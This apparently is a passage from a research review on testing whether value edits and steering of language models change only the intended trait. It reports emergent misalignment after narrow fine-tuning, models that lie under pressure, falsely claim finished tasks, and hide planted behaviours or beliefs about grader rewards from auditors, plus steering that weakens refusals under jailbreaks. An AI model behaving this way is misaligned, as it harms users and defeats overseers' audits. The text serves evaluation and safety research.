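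These verdicts don't show whether the edits were selective, because Nie and colleagues tested each edited model only on quarrels about its own target value. They did not check, for example, whether the Conformity edit changed verdicts about Benevolence. The only evidence that the edits preserved other values therefore comes from survey ratings, which have the same format as the training data.

Nie and colleagues measured other outcomes in only one behavioural test, which used text adventure games that record points, power-seeking and ethical violations. Lowering Achievement reduced the game score in all three models, as intended, and also reduced violations, a welcome side effect. Lowering Power had mixed results. In Llama, the measure of power-seeking rose by 5.5 and violations rose by 3.3, although its Power rating had clearly fallen in the survey. They give no margins of error for these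 changes, so some may be noise.

The preserved items did not include abilities either, and average MMLU scores fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points across the ten edits. This loss is small but larger than in Arora and colleagues' experiments, which used no preservation examples.

Averages can hide side effects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models, each to match the survey answers of five poorly represented personas, then checked how well they matched 58 others. The average side effects were small (d = 0.23 and 0.16) and not significant after correction for multiple tests, but a breakdown by country showed severe damage. One model, trained on five fairly religious American personas, had shifted its answers upwards for everyone, which worsened the match for people whose real answers were lower.

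A developer can test whether training that preserves some traits also preserves others by leaving some out of the training data. For a Conformity edit, the data could hold seven of the other nine values at their original ratings and omit Benevolence and Universalism, along with honesty and refusal. If the omitted traits stay within their margins on all three measurement methods, the preservation has generalised. If only the seven listed values stay within their margins, the model has learned to reproduce a set of ratings, and the developer has no reason to expect other unlisted traits to be preserved.

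## Telling a selective change from broad loosening

Few edits leave every non-target trait unchanged, so an evaluator usually has to work out what a set of changes has in common. The most worrying possibility is broad loosening, which can be mistaken for lower Conformity. A loosened model refuses fewer harmful requests, follows instructions less carefully, makes things up more often and shows less concern for the people its answers affect. Its text may also become less coherent.

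### What loosening can be confused with

A change of style can also move many scores together, as the shift between elaborate and terse answers did in Ong and colleagues' map, which it dominated. A model that has become terse may leave out warnings and kind words, and a judge may score it lower on care and caution, but it will still decline to help with fraud. Random damage makes answers worse in no particular direction. A damaged model gets facts wrong and becomes incoherent, and it may start refusing harmless requests while answering harmful ones.

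A coherent new character is harder to distinguish from loosening. A model playing a rebel may scorn rules but remain honest, while one playing a villain does harm on purpose. Loosening removes restraints, so a loosened model should cause harm mainly when a user asks for it. A model playing a villain gives harmful answers even to innocent requests. An evaluator therefore needs to test the model with ordinary questions as well as harmful requests.

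### Emergent misalignment

The clearest case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which training on one bad task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. For GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

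These rates depend on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original experiments found a rate of 20% on the eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three controls. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as its content. The third control, models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with such requests but did not offer harmful advice unprompted. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave malicious advice to people with innocent questions, so an evaluator who checked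 only refusals would have missed most of the harmful behavior.

Later studies make this contrast less clean. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions from the domain of the training data, so the scores reflect only spillover. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

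shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 for the controls, which in nearly every case used the same prompts with good answers. Dangerous answers to harmful requests also rose, with an average shift of 0.175, so weaker refusals and unprompted harm often occur together. Susceptibility ranged from 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B, although the training method may have had little effect on the latter's unusual architecture. Each combination had only one training run.

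The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 percentage points. But the model with the largest fall showed only a moderate shift in behaviour, and changes in ability correlated weakly with changes in honesty-related behaviours, so random damage doesn't explain most of the effect.

### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that training strengthens a character the model can already represent. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. Directions found this way overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics, and 82% of what they shared lay outside a comparable set of directions for style.

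Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a narrow fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a developer could keep the intended change and discard the rest.

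A rival explanation is that the spread is ordinary generalisation from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts that were closer. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the layer with the best result for each, though the pattern held across many layers. Models prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

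Li and colleagues also question whether the same internal direction underlies every case of misalignment. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04.

The two explanations are compatible if training strengthens a character mostly in situations that resemble the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which answers will change. Some reported effects may have simpler causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers equalised the lengths,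 the quick cure disappeared.

Value edits carry a similar risk. Nie and colleagues trained models to reject statements about following an organisation's protocols. A model could learn from such data that rules in general matter less, or that it is playing a character who doesn't care much about anything.

### Six tests and what they rule out

The sequence below is a proposal. Researchers have used most of the tests separately, but not as a set on a value edit.

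| Test | What a good result rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which less Conformity calls for more restraint | A general fall in restraint | Proposal |
| The reversed edit | Random damage | In use for steering; splitting the change in two is a proposal |
| A dose curve | Side effects as early as the intended effect | In use for steering and training |
| A check for one common factor | A single shift behind all the changes | In use for emergent misalignment; a proposal for value edits |
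| Comparison at equal target change | Side effects that the intended change doesn't require | In use for steering |
| The same checks under shifted conditions | Loosening that ordinary prompts hide | In use for refusals; a proposal for most other traits |

### Items that call for more restraint

A question about dress codes can't distinguish a less conforming model from a broadly loosened one, so the most useful items are those where following other people or a rule would lead to harm.

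| Item | Less Conformity predicts | Loosening predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the user's team inflates expense claims, and the user wants help to do the same | Declines more often | Helps more often |
| The user's friends all demand to know what another friend said in confidence | Advises keeping the secret | Advises telling them |
| Company rules forbid sales staff to mention a product's faults, and the user wants a script that follows the rules | Objects, or includes the faults | Writes the misleading script |
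| Several simulated colleagues agree on a wrong figure for a report | Keeps the correct figure | Accepts the wrong one, or stops checking |
| Several simulated colleagues agree on the correct figure | Keeps the correct figure | Makes more mistakes |

The last item catches a model that has merely become contrary, since such a model would abandon a correct answer because others share it.

Each item also needs a matching version without the group or rule, such as one where a user wants to inflate an expense claim for private reasons. This version measures restraint, and the difference in results between the two versions measures the influence of other people's expectations. The numbers below are invented.

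| Model | Declines without the group | Declines under group pressure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Selective edit | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Loosened | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Less conforming and loosened | 74% | 70% | 4 points |

Under group pressure, the model in the bottom row declines exactly as often as the original, even though it is both less conforming and less restrained. An evaluator who used only the group-pressure items, without their twins, would see no change.

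These items can't rule out every new character the edit might have given the model. A model that had become a principled rebel would pass all of them. A developer might be happy with that, but would still need to test the model's other traits.

### Reversing the edit and varying its strength

Since general damage doesn't reverse with the edit, an evaluator can extend the earlier check with a reversed vector by splitting each change in two:

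directed part = (change under the edit − change under the reversed edit) / 2
shared part = (change under the edit + change under the reversed edit) / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that coherence falls by 0.40 standard deviations under the edit and by 0.30 under its reverse. The shared part, which is the average of the two changes, is −0.35. The directed part, which is half the difference between them, is −0.05, so most of the fall is damage. If refusal instead falls by 0.50 under the edit and rises by 0.40 under its reverse, the shared part is −0.05 and the directed part is −0.45, so damage explains little of the fall.

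A general loosening edit can also reverse cleanly, so a clean reversal doesn't rule out loosening. If the reversed Conformity edit makes the model refuse harmless requests and hedge every statement, the edit probably changes restraint in general rather than Conformity alone. For a fine-tuned model, the reversed version is a second copy trained on Conformity ratings of 6 instead of 1.

A dose curve shows whether the target trait changes before the others. If it does, a developer may be able to stop at a strength where only the target has changed. Betley and colleagues tested models every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code in their coding before about step 40, and began to differ in misalignment only after that. But their coding was still changing when misalignment appeared, and the researchers doubt that stopping early would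 be enough to prevent it.

Rates can make a side effect seem to start later than it does. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each increase in the edit's strength lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1. The refusal rate goes from 99% to 97%, 93%, 83% and then 64%. The log-odds fall by the same amount at every step, but the rate falls only slightly at first. Evaluators should therefore plot log-odds or another graded score.

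Researchers should also plot results for individual questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) varied the share of insecure code in the training data. When prompts resembled that code, average misalignment rose steadily with the share, but misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Repeated training runs confirmed that this pattern was not noise.

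### Looking for one common factor

If loosening explains all the changes, the traits should move together from one edit to the next. Domingues and colleagues tested this on their 104 fine-tuned models. They subtracted each dataset's average profile, computed the correlations among the eight behaviours, and split the variation into independent components. The number of components that matter is

effective dimensions = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

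where pᵢ is the share of the variation that component i explains. The result is 1 if one component explains everything and 8 if eight components explain equal shares. It was 1.63 for the real data and 7.38 after shuffling. The largest component explained 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours got worse together along it.

That is good evidence of a common factor, but a second component, largely specific to deception, explained another 9.8%. Single misalignment scores did not capture such differences. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in their shift on at least one behaviour.

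Another test is to try to reverse the change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of steering towards honesty raised the score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers were still misaligned. If one factor had controlled both traits, restoring honesty should have removed the misalignment. However, steering may have raised honesty through a different mechanism from the one that lowered it.

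An evaluator of a Conformity edit can run the factor analysis across repetitions of the edit that use rebuilt vectors, new training seeds or different models. Varying only the strength of the same edit is unsuitable, because any two traits that change in proportion to the strength will correlate perfectly, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The evaluator should also check the average profile, because the analysis uses only differences between repetitions and would find no common factor if every repetition loosened the model by the same amount.

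Whether each measure rises or falls helps identify a factor. If honesty, care, refusal and instruction-following all fall, the factor is consistent with loosening. A factor that mainly changes length and elaboration is probably style.

### Asking whether the side effects were necessary

A comparison at equal target change, as described earlier, can show whether lowering Conformity requires the loss of restraint. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for safer alternatives to vectors that steer three behaviours, including power-seeking and self-awareness. They searched for a direction r that, once removed from the vector v, would restore refusals while keeping the steering effect and not increasing refusals of harmless requests:

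v\* = v − (r · v)r

In Qwen2.5 14B under adversarial conditions, the original vectors raised the share of harmful requests with unsafe answers from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered the share only to 18.8%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 7.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 1.5% without steering, 12.5% with the original vectors and 2.3% after the learned direction was removed. Most of the loss of safety was therefore not necessary for the intended change.

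The repaired vectors were not perfectly selective either. In Qwen2.5 7B, the unsafe share fell to 15.7%, below the unsteered model's 24.5%. The search rewards any increase in refusals of harmful requests, so it can make a model more guarded than it was before steering. Most developers would welcome that, but it is still an off-target effect.

### Repeating the checks under shifted conditions

Goyal and Daumé provide the best evidence that ordinary checks can miss loosening. They divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving behaviour that is closely related to the target but should stay the same, and robust specificity means preserving that behaviour under changed conditions.

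They tested five steering methods on four models of two to eight billion parameters:

- difference of means;
- a linear probe, which uses the direction that best separates wanted from unwanted answers;
- a supervised vector, trained to make wanted answers more likely;
- ReFT-r1, which combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector;
- partial orthogonalisation, which takes the direction for excessive refusal, removes part of its overlap with genuine refusal, and erases the result from the activations.

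The first use case was the overrefusal edit described earlier. Refusal of harmful requests was the control behaviour, and adversarial prompts were the changed conditions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points. All five methods included some protection for genuine refusals.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Harmless requests answered, harder set | Safe on harmful requests | Safe under adversarial conditions |
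|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 84% | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of means | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −21 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −3 | −25 |

Safety under adversarial conditions fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points. Only the supervised vector in Qwen2.5 7B caused significant losses on the knowledge and mathematics tests, lowering the MMLU score by 29 points. Leaving out the protection for genuine refusals made little difference.

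Part of the contrast between the last two columns may come from the percentage scale. Under difference of means, safety fell from 97% to 93% on ordinary harmful requests and from 55% to 27% under adversarial conditions. In log-odds, those falls are about 0.9 and 1.2, which are much closer than 4 and 28 percentage points. Some of the same loosening may have affected ordinary requests but changed their score less because it started near 100%. This can't be the full explanation, because in Gemma 2 2B ordinary safety rose by 4 points under every method while adversarial safety fell by 10 to 16.

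Goyal and Daumé offer another reason, which is that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a push towards answering harmless requests also affects the disguised ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

Their second use case was making models rely on a supplied passage when it contradicts what they remember. The control behaviour was answering from memory without a passage, and the changed condition was an irrelevant passage, such as one about the 1996 basketball championship for a question about 1994. In Qwen2.5 7B, the methods raised accuracy on the target by 21 to 27 points from 55%, and changed accuracy without a passage by between −3 and +5 points. With an irrelevant passage, accuracy fell by 17 to 24 points from only 25%. This looks more like too much of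 the intended trait than loosening, because the model had learned to rely on any passage.

Conditions that resemble the training data can expose hidden changes even without an adversary. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template like those in the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With that prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Further training a misaligned model on up to 10,000 good examples hid the problem in the same way.

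They also retested the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. The apparent intent of the data therefore affects how widely bad behaviour spreads, but a harmless stated purpose does not fully prevent the spread.

For a Conformity edit trained on survey ratings, the evaluator should therefore ask about secrets, fraud and false figures both in the survey format and in ordinary conversation. The evaluator should also ask the same questions in long conversations, in role-play and under adversarial pressure, and test the original model under the same conditions. Goyal and Daumé's three parts of specificity apply here. Knowledge and fluency tests measure general specificity, tests of honesty and Benevolence on ordinary prompts measure control specificity,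 and tests of those two traits under the other conditions measure robust specificity.

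## Judging a finished claim

Few published studies of steering run all three of these checks. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve methods and benchmarks from 2023 to 2025. Eight checked general specificity, five by measuring the coherence of the text and three by measuring scores on standard benchmarks. Only one fully checked a trait related to the target, and another did so partly. None checked related traits under changed conditions, and three checked only the target.

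A claim that an edit "did not degrade the model" may rest only on fluency and benchmark scores. Benchmark scores mostly held up even in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, which were prone to errors.

### What later papers add

Yang and colleagues cover much more, with 15 metrics that include fluency, several abilities, jailbreaks, needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness. They score each side effect before and after steering on the same prompts. They also repeated part of the test, but not the safety or bias measures, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller of their two models, most methods still produced the intended concept about as strongly as in English. But the answers lost more relevance to the request than in English under 11 of 13 methods, and more fluency under nine. For the difference-of-means vector, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61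 in the other languages, on a scale from 0 to 2, so an English-only test would have missed more than half of it.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closer to the check that all twelve earlier works lacked. It uses vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness, and measures how each changes the success of attacks on several model families. It covers only one non-target behaviour, refusal, but tests it under attack.

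Other papers measure the target behaviour better. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) scores it in open-ended answers and uses multiple-choice answers only as a sanity check. On multiple choice, the paper's safety constraint weakened the intended effect by at most about one percentage point.

*STR* (2026) trains its intervention to preserve specified non-target behaviours, so unchanged scores on those behaviours are little evidence about any others. The same is true of Nie and colleagues' preserved ratings.

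*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for steering papers. Applying the vector only to the inputs that need it hides any damage to the others, so the paper recommends that studies using this method report side effects both with selective steering and with the vector always on. It also recommends that, if constant steering ruins tasks the model could already do, researchers describe the vector as biasing the model towards certain answer labels, not as improving its reasoning.

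### What developers report

AI developers publish before-and-after results mainly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic bases part of its system cards for Claude models on an automated audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, an investigator model runs each Claude model through 2,300 simulated sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A separate judge model then scores roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour, including honesty and character.

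Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports losses as well as gains. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. It also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

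The card covers a broader set of traits than most steering papers measure, and it reports changes that the developer presumably did not want. But it compares whole versions of a model, which can differ in many parts of their training, so it can show that honesty under pressure fell without showing which part of the training lowered it. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, so the same score could count as a regression or an improvement depending on the baseline.

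A developer could produce much better evidence by running the same audit on the edited model, the model just before the edit, and a model given a sham edit. Other developers may also publish less detail than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model stingy after reading Anthropic's much longer one.

### Comparing the two models' answers

A list of traits can't reveal a change that nobody thought to list. One remedy is to give both models the same ordinary requests and have a program look for differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 requests from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the program grouped similar descriptions. The language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model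 uses more tables. A judge tested the hypotheses on 500 new requests, which gave two figures:

frequency = share of requests on which the judge sees the described difference
accuracy = share of those requests on which the hypothesis names the right model

The method worked well on a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. It detected the harmful advice, with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, and a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68. When applied to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it detected that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented.

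Kempf and colleagues' method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume the user was a woman. It detected real side effects, less detailed answers and more false statements, but missed the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to the test requests. They acknowledge that their framework cannot count differences that a search fails to find.

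A hypothesis with an accuracy below 100% can describe a difference in degree rather than a new behaviour. For example, the hypothesis about false statements had a frequency of 26.5% and an accuracy of 72%, so the judge attributed the behaviour to the fine-tuned model on about 19% of requests and to the original on about 7%. Some hypotheses may also be false alarms. An evaluator can estimate how many by running the whole search on two sets of answers from the original model.

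Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a judge finds no case of a behaviour in 500 requests, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. A model that receives 10,000 requests a day could still show the behaviour about 60 times daily.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look beneath the answers at the scores, called logits, that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, they compute

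Δ(v, x) = edited model's logit − original model's logit

The researchers do this at 30 positions in each of about 1,000 ordinary texts and count which tokens appear most often among the 100 largest increases. This can expose a tendency too weak to appear in sampled answers. They tested it on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and had then learned to hide them. The top tokens, which included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the beliefs.

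These tokens identify a topic but not what changed about it. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to a belief because they had the list, but an evaluator of a real edit would have to investigate further. Some tokens are also misleading. In a model trained on invented facts about baking and computer code, one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. The results also depend on the choice of text, since Spanish text revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. The method counts only increases, so for an edit that weakens a value, the evaluator should also run it with the two models swapped.

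### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model over many turns and follows up on anything suspicious. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit it. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

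The agent's success depended heavily on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to mistaken users, the planted behaviour closest to Conformity, in only 17. When the agent could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated scenarios, the transcripts drew its attention to some behaviours and away from others. It then found deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in only 37.

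These success rates are a poor measure of false alarms. The agent made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any one was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Some tools also created false leads. Steering the target towards honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A real value edit could be easier or harder to audit. Most edits don't train the model to conceal anything, which should help the agent. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow planted behaviours may be easier to find than changes spread thinly across a model. An evaluator could reduce false alarms by letting the agent question both the original and the edited model without telling it which is which, and keeping only the findings that distinguish them.

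### Comparing the models' internals

Some changes may be visible in a model's activations before they appear in any answer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features from two models' activations and shows which features belong to only one model. The paper presents this as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", to be followed by validation with other methods.

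In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. When the agent looked for a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of the easier models, a sparse autoencoder raised its successes from one run in 16 to eight, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit across all the models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that read or altered activations made the agent slightly worse on average. Kocher and colleagues compared their method with one that reads average differences in activations. That method found fewer relevant tokens and did worse when the training data included unrelated text.

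An internal difference can also be a false alarm, since later layers may ignore it.

Finding nothing with any of these searches is reassuring only if that search has detected a small change planted in a copy of the model as a positive control.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The levels below are a proposal for value edits. Each level also requires everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Evidence | Wording it supports |
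|---|---|---|
| 1 | One method scores the target before and after the edit, on prompts that the developer did not use to tune it | "The target moved on this measure" |
| 2 | Related traits and safety behaviours, scored in the same kind of answers, each moved less than the target | "The target moved more than the listed traits on this measure" |
| 3 | The same holds under at least two different methods, one of which records actions, and the target moved more than under sham edits | "The edit moved the target more than the listed traits" |
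| 4 | Every listed trait stayed within a margin set in advance, on measures that detected a planted change | "No change beyond the stated margin in the listed traits, on ordinary prompts" |
| 5 | The traits also stayed within their margins under adversarial prompts, in long conversations and in the other conditions of use | "No change beyond the stated margin in the listed traits, under the listed conditions" |

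Benchmark results can support an additional statement that general abilities held up, but they do not raise the level of the claim. A search that found no unlisted changes can also support an additional statement without raising the level, and the paper should describe both the search and the planted change it did find. A claim about an editing procedure, not just one edited model, also requires repeating the edit several times. If a trait fails its test, the claim should name that trait, as in "Conformity fell, and so did refusal of harmful requests". No level supports the claim that "only the intended trait changed".

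The table below applies these levels to four studies.

| Study | Level | Main limit | Wording its evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, first Conformity edit | 2, on average | Verdicts on quarrels did not move as intended | "Conformity ratings fell more than the average rating of the other values changed" |
| Goyal and Daumé, edits against overrefusal | 2, for most methods | One related trait, which failed under jailbreaks | "Overrefusal changed more than ordinary safety, but safety under jailbreaks fell" |
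| Ong and colleagues, steering of 67 behaviours | 1 | Many other behaviours moved too | "The target moved in judged answers, and so did these other behaviours" |
| *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 53 traits | 1 | No scores for traits that were not steered | "These traits moved in judged answers" |

A low level is not always a criticism. Ong and colleagues, like Goyal and Daumé, set out to find side effects, and their results are more useful to a developer than a vague claim of selectivity. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* audited which traits steering can move. Even its tests of 171 pairs of traits steered both traits together, so they can't show how steering one affects the other. One of its two models was also the judge, so it graded its own answers, and the paper compared this judge with another on only three traits.

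Nie and colleagues already have a sham edit and a second measurement method. To reach level 3, they would also need a Conformity edit that moves both ratings and actions as intended, and separate results for each of the other nine values under both methods.
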